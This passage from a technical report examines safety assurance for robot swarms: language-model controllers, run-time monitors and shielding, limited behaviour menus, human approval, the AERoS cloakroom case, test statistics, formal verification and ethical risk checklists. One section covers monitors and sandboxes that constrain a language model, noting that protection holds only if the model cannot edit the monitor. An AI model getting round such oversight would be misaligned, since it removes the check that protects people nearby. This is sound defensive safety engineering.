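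Most of the evidence also comes from simulation. Zhu and colleagues gave one demonstration with six real robots. Ji and colleagues also used real robots, but these had no cameras and got information about their surroundings from an indoor tracking system. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o, the success rate was 74% with a model that reviewed videos of the simulated runs and 71% without it. With 600 trials for each version, this difference could easily be chance.

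Zhu and colleagues partly avoid the micro-macro problem by letting the robots form a temporary hierarchy. The robots pass sensor data up to a lead robot, and the model can write code for the group as if it were a single robot. This makes the code easier to write, but if the lead robot sends false information about the surroundings, the whole group gets code based on that error.

### The case for letting robots adapt

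Disasters produce situations that engineers did not anticipate, and a fixed program can also cause harm in them. The gas-mapping swarm, for example, could drive past a trapped person without alerting anyone. A swarm that can interpret its sensor data might at least call for help, as the robots did in the LLM2Swarm demonstration.

The foraging experiment supports the narrower argument that a program tuned for one situation may not suit others. The conventional program was tuned through the equivalent of 600 hours of simulated runs with six robots in one arena. Across all set-ups, the language model's robots collected an average of 70% more items. Their advantage was largest where items lay in clusters and smallest where items were scattered at random. The comparison favours the language model somewhat, because the conventional program was tuned only once. But tuning it for all 36 set-ups would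 have taken about 21,600 hours, and a rescue service cannot tune a program for a building it has never seen.

Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz argue that robots that exchange messages in plain language are easier for people to audit. An investigator could read that robot 4 reported a blocked door and robot 9 went round the back, which is clearer than a table of numbers. Live supervision is harder because of the volume of messages. If thirty robots each send a message every ten seconds, they produce 10,800 an hour.

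A readable explanation can also be wrong about why a robot acted. In Li and colleagues' system, the model produced a reason with every choice, but the robot's software only logged the reason. In their printed example, the reason for going back to an earlier spot was partly that the robot "is set to" do so, but the prompt as printed contains no such setting. Ruan and colleagues found that incoming messages often predicted an agent's next move better than what the agent could see did, yet the content of the messages was only weakly linked to the group's success. Investigators should therefore keep the sensor data and commands as well as the conversation.

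Hauert also wants swarms to use advances in AI, but wants people to be able to monitor, control and validate their emergent behaviour. The question is how much freedom the robots can have before people can no longer do this.

### A safety monitor that can overrule the model

Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz list safeguards including human supervision, software that detects anomalies, and sandboxing, which blocks a model's access to certain parts of the robot. For example, sandboxing could prevent a model from switching off communications. They also suggest running several models on each robot, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

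Engineers often let a separate safety mechanism check a learned controller. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes two closely related methods. In run-time assurance, a verified safety controller takes over when the main one gets close to breaking a safety condition. In run-time shielding, the monitor changes an unsafe command as little as possible. One way to write this is

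$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in U(x)} \lVert u - u_{\text{model}} \rVert,$$

where $u_{\text{model}}$ is the command from the model and $U(x)$ is the set of commands that are safe in the robot's current situation $x$. A safe command passes unchanged, and an unsafe one gives way to the nearest safe command.

A robot that takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs $0.5v + v^2/2$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second. If a person is a metre away and the robot has to stop half a metre short of them, the monitor limits its speed to about 0.6 metres per second, regardless of the model's commands. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the robot is climbing stairs or looking for victims, so the protection still works when the program changes, as long as the model cannot edit the monitor.

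*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends that a monitor get its information through channels separate from the main software. Otherwise one fault can affect both. For example, if the monitor and the language model rely on the same camera and dust on the lens hides a person, neither will detect that person.

Monitors can also check whole plans. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which takes safety rules that the system's designer set beforehand, interprets them for the robot's current surroundings and produces a plan that follows them. According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, RoboGuard cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. This is a large improvement, but the unsafe plans that still get through add up in a swarm. If each of thirty robots produced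 one dangerous plan an hour and 2.5% got through, the swarm would carry out one about every 80 minutes.

A monitor on one robot may also miss dangers that come from the group. The robots on the crowded stairs could each keep their distance and obey their speed limit, yet together block the firefighters. The swarm also needs a group rule, such as no more than two robots on a flight of stairs, and a way to enforce it when messages are lost.

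Some hazards are difficult to put into rules. A monitor for a robot with many different tasks may need an equally broad understanding of safety, which *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes as an open challenge. "Do not disturb rubble that supports a person" is a sensible rule, but checking it takes much more than measuring a distance. A second foundation model might help as the monitor, but engineers would then have to assure that model too.

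### Limiting the menu

Developers can also let the model choose only from behaviours they have already tested, as Li and colleagues did. After a robot dropped off an item, the model could send it back to its last successful spot, have it follow a trail left by other robots or have it search somewhere new. If the model answered too late or chose an option that was not on the list, the robot used its conventional program. This happened in only three of 53,189 calls, but the software could not detect an unwise choice that was on the list.

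The language model took 6.6 seconds on average to answer, and a robot moving at the experiment's top speed of 0.3 metres per second travels about two metres in that time. This delay is acceptable for deciding where to search but far too long for avoiding a falling beam, so the conventional program must still handle fast reactions.

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses small language models to arrange approved actions into longer plans, and separate software rejects any plan that is malformed or uses an unapproved action. With no examples in the prompt, one model produced no valid plans for 50 test commands. After extra training, it produced valid plans for 72% of them, and for 98% when the prompt also contained two examples. "Valid" means only that the software accepts the plan, which could still send every robot up the stairs at once. Majeed and Majid say their system does not prove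 safety while the robots are running.

A group of robots is easier to test when it has fewer behaviours to choose from. There are 496 ways to divide thirty identical robots among three behaviours, such as twelve returning, ten following trails and eight searching elsewhere. Developers can simulate all of these in several buildings. With ten behaviours, there are more than 200 million ways. A few broad behaviours that engineers have tested in every mixture are therefore safer than many behaviours tested only one at a time.

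### Asking for approval again

Requiring a person to approve each change restores some human control, but the person has to understand what they are approving. A firefighter probably cannot review a page of code in a minute, but could judge a request such as "stop mapping gas and send ten robots into the building" if it came with a map and the known risks. Approval suits changes of goal better than changes of code, because the firefighter knows about collapsed buildings but not about programming errors.

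Approval adds to the time needed to generate a program, which was about six minutes in Ji and colleagues' demonstration. One approval request should cover the whole group, because thirty separate requests would overload the operator. If the link is down, the swarm has to continue with its last approved behaviour or stop where it will not block anyone.

These limits work best together. A rescue swarm could choose freely from a short list of behaviours, request approval before changing its goal, and keep a monitor that no model can alter. Requests for new code could wait until after the mission, when engineers have time to write and test it.

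### Assurance for behaviour that robots learn

Researchers at the University of York have developed guidance for this kind of testing. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out how developers can build a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The guidance does not cover language models that write code, but the same sequence of steps would suit them too.

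Developers work in six stages. They define the component's part in the system's safety, turn this into requirements, plan the training and testing, train the model, verify it, and test it in the complete system. If the model fails a requirement, they go back to an earlier stage. A team independent of the people who trained the model writes the verification plan. If training takes place in a simulator, the simulator has to behave like the real world and cover the conditions the robot will meet.

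The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, and it may spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones. Imrie and colleagues also appear to allow a collision on at most one mission in ten. They set a collision limit partly because recovering a damaged vehicle would put workers at risk. The figures are illustrative, and a rescue service would need stricter ones. A swarm would also need requirements for the group, such as clearing the stairs within a minute of an order.

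Even the lenient collision limit takes time to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle collides on fewer than one mission in ten, the team needs 29 missions without a collision. At ten minutes each, these take almost five hours, and the team has to start again after any change that could affect collisions. A rescue service could do this overnight, but not during a rescue while a crew is waiting.

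## A cloakroom delivery swarm: from hazards to a safety case and tests

Developers have more time to test a swarm for a known building than a rescue crew has at a disaster. Researchers at the University of Bristol are using a public cloakroom to work out how developers should use that time. In their scenario, robots store jackets and bags at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors and return them on request. The robots don't learn during use, so any unexpected behaviour comes from how they interact.

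*DOTS* (Jones, Milner and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of 20 round robots that cost about £1,000 each. Each robot is 25 centimetres wide, weighs 3 kilograms and can drive at 2 metres per second. It slides under a small platform called a carrier, lifts it with up to 2 kilograms on top, and drives off. It has five cameras and a ring of laser sensors that measure distances up to 3 metres.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a process for assuring the safety of emergent behaviour, with this cloakroom as its example. The process adapts the York guidance on machine learning, keeping the guidance's six stages. The team developed it because existing robot standards deal with single robots and don't cover hazards that only a group can cause.

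### One hazard through six stages

In the first stage, which sets the scope, developers describe the building, the robots and the service they expect, and then list the hazards. One hazard in the paper is "the blocking of critical paths". Suppose a wheel motor fails while a robot is crossing the passage to a fire exit. The robot stops, two others try to steer round it and meet a fourth coming the other way, and all four end up standing in the passage. The requirement at this stage is only that the swarm must keep the passage usable, however the robots coordinate.

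In the second stage, developers turn such statements into measurable limits, which AERoS groups under performance, adaptability, human safety and environment. For the first three groups, it calls for separate limits for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst case. The main limits for the cloakroom are as follows.

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 m/s, no faults | Fewer than one a day |
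| The same collisions, with faults | Less than 0.1% more when 10% of robots lose all communication, or when half the wheel motors fail on 50% of robots |
| Robots standing still outside the delivery site | Under 10% of the swarm at any time; a robot counts after 10 seconds |
| Speed within 3 m of an attendee | Below 0.25 m/s |
| Speed within 2 m of trained staff | Below 0.5 m/s |
| Supervision | 5 to 20 robots per trained person |
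| Crowding | The swarm must work with up to four boxes and robots per square metre |

A safety engineer reviewed the limits, and the team checked all but one of its requirements in a simulated copy of a 4 by 4 metre laboratory. The exception was the requirement that robots operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots those people's locations.

The third stage covers data, including what the tests must record and what the robots can know. Tests must include every listed fault and weight each test environment equally. A box counts as delivered only if all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. Robots may exchange data only within 5 metres of each other. For the blocked passage, testers would need a map of the passage and every robot's position over time.

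In the fourth stage, developers design the swarm's behaviour by hand, by copying nature or by evolving it on a computer. They test whether the swarm does its job and log the reasons for their design. They might protect the passage by having robots plan routes around it or by letting only one robot in at a time.

The fifth stage verifies the chosen behaviour against the safety limits. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest testing motor faults in simulation or on real robots, because the physics of a broken wheel is hard to model mathematically. They consider a probabilistic model better suited to checking the limit on stationary robots.

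In the sixth stage, developers install the behaviour on the real robots, log any differences from the earlier tests and try realistic scenarios. They must be able to shut down the whole swarm in an emergency. A shutdown that leaves robots standing in the passage would create the hazard it is supposed to prevent, so developers should test the shutdown while robots are in the passage.

Each stage also contributes to the safety case. AERoS uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the reasons and evidence for it. The paper leaves a worked example of the entire process to future work, but an argument for the blocked passage might look like this:

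- **Claim:** People can use the passage at all times while up to 20 robots are working.
  - Working robots stay out of the passage. *Evidence:* simulations and trials that record every entry.
  - If a robot breaks down there, the others keep away and staff remove it within a minute. *Evidence:* trials with disabled motors, and timed drills.
  - The tests resemble a real event. *Evidence:* comparisons of crowding, floor plan and running time.

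A failed drill would undermine the second reason. The developers might then change the robots' rules, add staff or lower the maximum number of robots.

### What the limits allow

The limit on stationary robots gets easier to meet as the swarm grows. In a swarm of ten or fewer, one stationary robot breaks the limit because it makes up at least 10% of the swarm. A swarm of 20 may have one stationary robot, and a swarm of 100 may have nine. If each robot stands still 2% of the time, independently of the others, a swarm of 20 would break the limit about 6% of the time, while a swarm of 100 would almost never break it.

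Doorways, however, stay the same width when an organiser adds robots. Carriers are 33 centimetres wide, so three loaded robots side by side fill a one-metre doorway. In a swarm of 100, the nine stationary robots could block three such doorways without breaking the limit. The safety case therefore needs a rule about where robots may stop, as well as how many may be stationary.

The speed limit within 3 metres of an attendee can slow the whole cloakroom. If an attendee stands in the middle of the 4-by-4-metre laboratory, even the corners are less than 3 metres away, so the limit applies to every robot. Crossing the room then takes 16 seconds instead of about two and a half.

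The robots may also detect attendees too late to obey it. A robot at full speed needs about half a metre to slow to 0.25 metres per second, even if it brakes as hard as it can accelerate, so it would have to detect the person at least 3.5 metres away. Its lasers only reach 3 metres. The location devices could solve this, but they are the one requirement that the team did not check in simulation. And if a visitor hands in a jacket with the device in its pocket, the robots will slow down near the jacket instead of the visitor.

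Other limits need clearer wording before anyone can test them. The fault tests require half of a robot's wheel motors to fail, but these robots have three wheels, so testers have to decide whether one or two should fail. AERoS requires robots to weigh less than 3 kilograms to limit the force of a collision. Jones and colleagues list the robot's weight as 3 kilograms, and a full load brings it to 5.

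Supervision is easier to plan for. By the fan-out formula, one person can supervise 20 robots only if each works alone for 19 times as long as it takes to help it. If each request takes 30 seconds, each robot must work alone for nine and a half minutes. A swarm of 200 would need between 10 and 40 trained people. AERoS also allows fewer than five robots to request help from a trained person at a time. This prevents overload, but a fifth stuck robot would have to wait before requesting help. A robot blocking the fire exit should be able to request help immediately.

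### How long the tests would take

AERoS gives these limits but doesn't specify how long testing should last. The estimates below are this report's own calculations. They assume that collisions happen independently at a constant average rate, that test days resemble real events, and that observers record every collision.

If no collision occurs in $n$ days, the average rate is below about $3/n$ per day with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a swarm that averages three collisions over the test period would have only a 5% chance of having none ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). Three collision-free days therefore support a rate below one a day. To support a rate below one in 1,000 days, testers would need 3,000 collision-free days, or more than eight years. Testing ten identical cloakrooms at the same time would reduce this to 300 days.

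A swarm that meets the limit can easily fail this three-day test. If it averages one collision every two days, it has only a 22% chance of going three days without one, and if it averages one every ten days, the chance is 74%. Testers could continue after a single collision, but would then need about 4.7 days in total to reach the same confidence.

"Fewer than one a day" could refer to the average number of collisions or to the share of days without one, so the developers have to say which they intend before they start. An average just below one collision a day would still mean a collision on about 63% of days. If the organisers want 99 days out of 100 to pass without one, the test needs 299 collision-free days in a row.

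The limit of a 0.1% increase under faults is practically impossible to test. Suppose testers run the swarm for equal periods with and without faults. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1% increase, the number of collisions they need in each condition is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.64 + 0.84)^2}{0.001^2} \approx 12 \text{ million}.$$

The numbers 1.64 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 95% and the 80%. At one collision a day, each condition would take about 34,000 years. A simulator could run much faster than real time, but it would have to reproduce collision rates to within a tenth of a percent. The cloakroom simulations were far less accurate than that when researchers compared them with real robots.

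AERoS has a better limit for the same purpose, fewer than two high-impact collisions a day when robots are faulty. A day and a half without a collision would support it. An absolute limit is also more useful to an event organiser, because a 0.1% increase on one collision a day is one extra collision in 1,000 days.

### Checking every path through a model

Formal verification covers every possible run of a model, whereas tests show only what happened in the runs carried out. The idea of applying it to emergent behaviour is about two decades old. In *On formal specification of emergent behaviours in swarm robotic systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005) used formal logic to specify a swarm's properties, probably for the first time, according to their university's record.

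For the cloakroom, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, describe a robot's work as movement between six states.

```
SEARCHING -----> PICKUP -----> DROP-OFF -----> back to SEARCHING
    ^               ^              ^
    |               |              |
    v               v              v
 AVOIDING        AVOIDING       AVOIDING
```

A robot searches for a carrier, picks it up and drops it off. From each of these states it can switch to avoiding an obstacle and then return to the state it left. If $P_a$ is the chance of having to avoid an obstacle in one time step and $P_s$ the chance of finding a carrier, the robot moves from searching to pickup with probability $(1-P_a)P_s$.

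Suppose $P_a$ is 0.2, $P_s$ is 0.1 and avoiding an obstacle always takes one step. The robot finds a carrier in the first step with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. It keeps searching with probability 0.72 and has to avoid something with probability 0.2. To get the chance of success within three steps, a program adds up every route, including the one in which the robot avoids an obstacle, returns and then finds a carrier:

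$$0.08 + 0.72 \times 0.08 + (0.72^2 + 0.2) \times 0.08 \approx 0.195.$$

A probabilistic model checker does this for much larger models. It can calculate the chance that a robot enters a forbidden area within 200 seconds, or print a sequence of steps that leads there. Engineers can use this sequence, called a counterexample, to find out what went wrong.

State explosion limits how detailed such a model can be. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which checking models close to the robots' actual programs was feasible only with fewer than four robots.

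The cloakroom study therefore counts how many robots are in each state, without tracking which robot is which. For 20 robots with six states each, this leaves 53,130 combinations instead of about 3.7 million billion. But a count such as "twelve searching, eight avoiding" does not show whether any robot is at the fire exit, so the study had to add that information from simulations.

Engineers can also verify a swarm in two steps. O’Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019), in *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, first verified the design of each vehicle and then used the vehicles' specifications to verify the swarm. They tried this on large swarms of simple robots and small groups of autonomous boats. The two-step approach saves work because the second step can ignore the details of each vehicle's software. However, a fault that makes a robot violate its specification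 also undermines the proof about the swarm.

### One fire exit, tested in four ways

Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the fire-exit hazard with a probabilistic model, two simulators and real robots, expecting the combined evidence to give more confidence than any one method. The room was 3.7 metres square and contained five robots and three carriers. A red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in one corner represented the space in front of the exit, and no robot was supposed to enter it. No more than one robot at a time was supposed to enter the 50-centimetre-wide amber zone around it.

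The simpler simulator left out most of the physics. In it, robots always recognised objects correctly, and carriers disappeared once delivered. The team used it for 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each. The more detailed simulator modelled friction, collisions and sensor noise and ran the same code as the real robots, but the team used it for only ten trials. The team then ran five trials with real robots, using cameras around the room to track each robot's position.

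The researchers then built probabilistic models from the simulation data and checked about 55 properties with a program called PRISM. Every method showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule. In the model based on the simpler simulator, PRISM found a counterexample in which a robot was in the red zone at step 11, about 11 seconds after the start.

The methods disagreed on how often this happened.

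| Source | Trials | Red zone occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Model built from the simpler simulator | 1,000 | 14 of 200 sampled moments (7%) |
| Detailed simulator, and the model built from it | 10 | 46 of 200 seconds (23%) |
| Real robots | 5 | 73 of 200 seconds (37%) |

The estimate rises as the method gets closer to reality. A developer who stopped at the simpler simulator would have seen less than a fifth of the problem. The gap between the detailed simulator and reality was even larger for more than one robot in the amber zone, with 11 seconds in the simulator and 44 in reality. A single robot was in the zone for 31 seconds in the simulator and 80 in reality.

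Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movements and to small simulation errors that add up over a trial. With five and ten trials, chance could explain some of the difference. The real measurements also had gaps because the cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, for instance when it was under a carrier. Position data covered between 79% and 90% of each trial, and the longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds.

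The published amber times also look inconsistent. The researchers say they counted a robot in the red zone as being in the amber zone too, but in the detailed simulator the red zone was occupied for 46 seconds and the amber zone for only 42 (11 plus 31). The red-zone figures are probably safer to rely on.

The agreement between methods is less impressive than it sounds, because the robots had no instruction to avoid the exit. In the real trials, coloured tape marked the zones for human observers and had no effect on the robots. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor. If five robots were spread at random over the room, at least one would be in the zone for about 91 of 200 seconds, which is not far from the real robots' 73 seconds. Any reasonable test would have found this violation. A harder test of the combined approach would be whether it could find a rare violation by robots that do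 try to keep clear.

The model checker also cannot independently confirm the simulation results, because its probabilities come from the simulations. If a simulator underestimates how often robots reach the exit, the model does too. The researchers averaged the data over all trials before building the model, which can hide rare events. If robots blocked the exit for a whole trial once in 1,000 trials, this would add only 0.2 seconds to the average.

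But the model did help the researchers find that robots in the simpler simulator spent more time avoiding obstacles than searching, picking up or dropping off. This could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving out of each other's way without getting any work done. A test for stationary robots would miss livelock because the robots never stop moving. The team plans to limit it with random time-outs.

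### Fixing the exit and testing again

To keep robots away from the exit, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a Bluetooth beacon on the door and programming the robots to avoid it. The robots could also locate themselves using markers on the walls. In a test by Jones and colleagues, this method was accurate to about 6 centimetres, far less than the width of the amber zone. However, a crowd could hide the markers, and a beacon's battery can run out. A cautious design would use both methods and have a robot stay where it is if the two conflict, unless it might already be in the passage.

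The team would then have to repeat the trials. By the rule of three, 1,000 simulated trials without an entry into the red zone would show that robots enter it in fewer than 0.3% of trials. Each trial lasts 200 seconds, so a five-hour event is as long as 90 trials. At just under 0.3% per trial, robots would enter the zone at almost one event in four. Five trials with real robots and no entries would prove much less, since a swarm that enters the zone in 45% of trials has a 5% chance of passing all five.

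Short trials can also miss hazards that build up slowly. Every trial began with working robots in the deposit area and ended after 200 seconds, so a jam that takes 20 minutes to form could not appear. At a real event, robots break down, batteries run low and dropped boxes stay on the floor. Some tests therefore have to last as long as an event, even if that means running fewer tests.

The laboratory is too small to test some of the other limits. AERoS requires the swarm to cope with four objects per square metre, but five robots and three carriers come to only about 0.6. In a room 4 metres square, only robots in opposite corners can be more than 5 metres apart, so nearly all the robots are within communication range of each other. In a cloakroom for 10,000 people, most would be out of range. There were also no visitors in the laboratory to try to use the exit.

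### How many robots before a behaviour appears?

If a swarm passes its tests with 20 robots, a busy organiser may want to use 30. Checking every size separately would never end, and even a proof for 20 robots may not hold for 21. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, give the example of ten flying robots that stay in formation until somebody adds an eleventh.

Their solution, a form of parameterised verification, treats the number of robots as an unknown and looks for an emergence threshold, a number $t$ such that every swarm of $t$ or more robots has a given behaviour. Researchers found by experiment that the beacon swarm needed at least five robots to move, but trials with small groups cannot prove that a behaviour will persist in every larger group.

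The method tracks a few robots individually and records only which states the others occupy, without counting them. This gives one finite model for swarms of any size. The program follows the model's possible paths, cutting off loops after enough repetitions, and counts how many robots the most demanding path needs. Adding robots beyond that number cannot change whether the swarm has the behaviour, so an ordinary model checker can settle the question for all larger swarms by checking one swarm of that size.

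Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to a simple rule for gathering robots on a five-by-five grid. They checked whether every robot knows that the whole group will eventually become connected and stay connected. A swarm of 16, the critical size, fails this check, which proves that every larger swarm fails too. Simulations could not prove this, however many were run.

The failure is not very surprising. A robot is supposed to turn back if it loses a neighbour and fewer than a set number of its other neighbours can still detect the lost robot. That number was set to zero, and a count can't be below zero, so the robots never turned back. The example shows how the method works, but it is little evidence of how well the gathering rule would perform with a sensible setting.

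Developers of a cloakroom swarm could use the method to look for unwanted behaviour, such as a permanent jam. If they found that jams are possible in every swarm of 30 or more robots, they would know that adding robots could not fix the problem. They could not conclude that 29 robots are safe, because the calculated threshold may not be the smallest one. The method can show whether a jam is possible, but not how likely it is. The published model is also a small grid whose edges join up, so a robot that leaves on the right comes back on the left. A model of a cloakroom would need walls and doors, where jams are most likely to form.

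### What researchers have added since 2023

Several later projects fill gaps in AERoS, though none of them provides a complete safety case for the cloakroom.

One gap is human error. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* (Winter, Downer and colleagues, 2024) criticises risk analyses that trace an accident through a simple chain to one failed robot. The AERoS paper acknowledges that its chain from robot fault to swarm hazard is simplified. The SOTEC framework adds structural, organisational, epistemic (knowledge-related) and cultural sources of risk to the technical ones. To apply it, a sociologist observed the cloakroom's developers at work and discussed each source of risk with them.

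The passage can become blocked even when no robot is broken. Suppose a concert ends early and a queue forms at the cloakroom. The manager sends out ten more robots than the safety case allows, visitors put bags down beside the exit, and the only trained supervisor is calming an angry customer. The robots then jam in the narrowed passage. A test that only disables motors would not reveal this hazard.

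Winter and colleagues also want analysts to consider how plausible a scenario is and how strong the knowledge behind it is, rather than relying only on probabilities. This seems right for a queue after a concert, since nobody has data on how cloakroom managers behave with robots. Developers still have to choose which plausible scenarios to test, because they can invent far more than they can stage.

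A second gap is keeping the safety case up to date. If developers add a beacon at the exit, some old evidence no longer applies, and somebody has to find every claim that relied on it. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, built a tool that redraws part of the argument whenever the properties or results from PRISM change. They also plan to cover claims that need evidence during use. A monitor would reopen a claim for review if it detected that an assumption, such as the number of people in the room, no longer held.

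So far, only the design phase has been carried out, for a single robot that inspects a nuclear store. The tool produces a partial safety case, and engineers still have to link results from a second verification program by hand. The tool can keep the safety argument consistent with the latest results, but it cannot check whether the model used to produce them resembles the cloakroom.

Testing outside the laboratory is also rare. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares four case studies of robots in mining, industry, homes and nuclear sites. It lists the move from benchmark environments to actual workplaces as an open problem for industrial robots, and identifies a need for stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions in mining. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330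 papers on swarms and found that 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

Their own experiment used eight drones that checked for collisions during flight. About every half second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the drones braked and hovered. The researchers tested the system by ordering the drones to the same point. It detected all 140 attempted collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

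This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. If the 140 attempts were independent, the result would support a detection rate above 97.9% with 95% confidence. But the drones shared the same weather, software and radio network, so the attempts were not independent.

The drones received only about 60% of the messages they should have. Phillips and colleagues reason that if each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, at least one of five gets through with a probability of $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%. This assumes that losses are independent, whereas interference can block several messages in a row. Five broadcasts also have to fit into the time available. If a drone looks $T$ seconds ahead and messages take $d$ seconds to arrive, the interval between broadcasts can be at most

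$$\frac{T-d}{4}.$$

The paper adds the delay instead of subtracting it, which appears to be a sign error. With $T = 4$ and a typical delay of half a second, the interval between broadcasts can be almost 0.9 seconds, so broadcasting every half second is fast enough. The longest delay in the experiments was about 2.8 seconds. If every message took that long, only three broadcasts would fit within $T$, and the chance that at least one gets through would fall to about 94%.

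Cloakroom robots could use the same check to avoid hitting each other, and braking is easier on the ground than in the air. But robots that stop to avoid a collision count as stationary after ten seconds, and they block the exit if they stop in front of it. A swarm that stops often could therefore meet the collision limit but fail the limit on stationary robots. Developers have to measure collisions, stationary robots and access to the exit in the same trials, with the same settings.

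## Rules, risk assessment and oversight for a swarm in public use

A swarm on public streets may have dozens of owners and meet people who have never heard of it, whereas a cloakroom has one organiser, one floor plan and trained staff. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional courier swarm of small ground robots owned by local communities. A robot waits on every street corner or every floor of a building. Residents call one to fetch a package, a pastry from the local coffee shop or something they are swapping with a neighbour. When an item has to travel further, the robots pass it to robots from the next community.

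These relays can create a hazard even when every robot is working properly. Suppose forty buildings own five robots each, and many of the robots' routes meet outside a hospital. Two robots stand side by side for 45 seconds to hand over a parcel. At 60 handovers an hour, an average of 1.5 robots are standing at the entrance. In a busy hour with 240 handovers, the average is six, and if handovers start at random times, ten or more robots are there almost a fifth of the time. A patient on crutches may then be unable to get past.

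### Ten questions about the robot and the group

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before deploying a swarm. The first two come before any testing. Winfield and colleagues later sorted the questions into three about single robots and seven about the swarm. For the couriers, the questions might look like this.

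| Subject | Concerns | Question for the courier swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethics | Group | Do residents want the service, and does it do more good than harm? |
| 2. Law | Group | Does it comply with the rules on machines, pavements and personal data? |
| 3. Accountability | Group | Can investigators reconstruct how a jam formed? |
| 4. User interaction | Group | Can somebody stop the robots or move them away? |
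| 5. Physical harm | One robot | Can a robot run into someone or trip them up? |
| 6. Physical harm | Group | Can the robots block an entrance together? |
| 7. Unsafe behaviour | One robot | Can a dirty sensor send a robot into the road? |
| 8. Unsafe behaviour | Group | Can a failed relay leave a patient without medicine? |
| 9. Security | One robot | Can a hacker take over a robot? |
| 10. Security | Group | Can one planted robot draw the others to the wrong place? |

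A developer could have a good answer to question 5 but not to question 6. A light robot that brakes in time is unlikely to injure anybody, but ten of them can still block the hospital entrance. Testing one robot on a test track can provide much of the evidence for question 5, but tests for question 6 must use the full number of robots at a real entrance during a busy hour.

Developers also have to check that their answers don't conflict. Hunt and Hauert work through the list for 100 floating "bubblebots" that would show pollution in a harbour by changing colour. Under question 4, an operator broadcasts a stop message, the robots pass it on, and they all gather in one area for collection. Under question 6, the robots have to stay apart, because a dense cluster could damage boats. The emergency stop would create the crowding that the other safeguard is meant to prevent. A recall order that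 sent 200 couriers to one depot would crowd a pavement in the same way. Because the robots relay the stop message, it may also fail to arrive when the swarm is malfunctioning and the operator needs it.

For question 8, Hunt and Hauert suggest starting with pollutants that are not dangerous and that a person can easily check. Couriers could start with pastries and carry medicines only after they have shown how often parcels go missing.

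Hunt and Hauert call the checklist preliminary. Its main weakness is that "satisfactorily" has no threshold, and the engineers who built the swarm judge their own answers. Almost any swarm could physically harm someone, so a yes or no to question 6 is not much use. A better answer would set a limit, for instance that the robots never narrow the clear part of the entrance to less than 1.5 metres for longer than ten seconds.

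### The ethical risk assessment

In an ethical risk assessment, a team lists what could go wrong, estimates the risk of each hazard and chooses a mitigation. Winfield and colleagues base their assessment of the courier swarm, which has ten entries, on BS 8611. This British guide extends risk assessment beyond injuries to ethical harm, meaning "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". The process is the same for a swarm as for one robot, except that the team considers hazards from both the individual robots and the swarm as a whole.

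| Hazard | Level | Main mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, or blocked throughways | Medium | Small, visible, audible robots that avoid gathering |
| Robots collect sensitive information | Medium | Process data on board and delete it regularly |
| People send illegal goods, such as drugs | Medium | Identify senders; let authorities open random parcels |
| Communities distrust the swarm | High | Local people help design, own and control it |
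| Delivery workers lose jobs | Medium | Focus on unmet needs; let users ask for a human |
| Only some communities can afford robots | High | Government investment or subsidies |
| People receive goods they did not agree to | Low | Ask for consent first; make the contents visible |
| Nobody knows who owns or operates the swarm | Medium | Put contact details on every robot |
| The robots' design is not sustainable | Medium | Easy maintenance and recycling |
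| Easy delivery encourages overconsumption | Medium | Favour sharing and local shops |

Winfield and colleagues estimated these levels of likelihood. They could not have measured them, because no such swarm is in use, and they present the case only to highlight the main issues. The levels are useful for deciding what to discuss, but a developer could not use "medium" as evidence in a safety case.

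A "medium" likelihood could also refer to one trip, one robot or a whole city. If 200 robots each make 20 trips a day and one trip in 100,000 injures somebody, an assessor rating a single trip might call the likelihood low. The city would have an injury about every 25 days, a rate that residents would probably call high.

Like the wildfire assessment, the table leaves out severity, although BS 8611 includes it in its definition of ethical risk. The first entry also combines a bruised shin, a single-robot hazard that softer bumpers might prevent, with a delayed ambulance, a group hazard that bumpers would not affect. I would split that entry before discussing any other.

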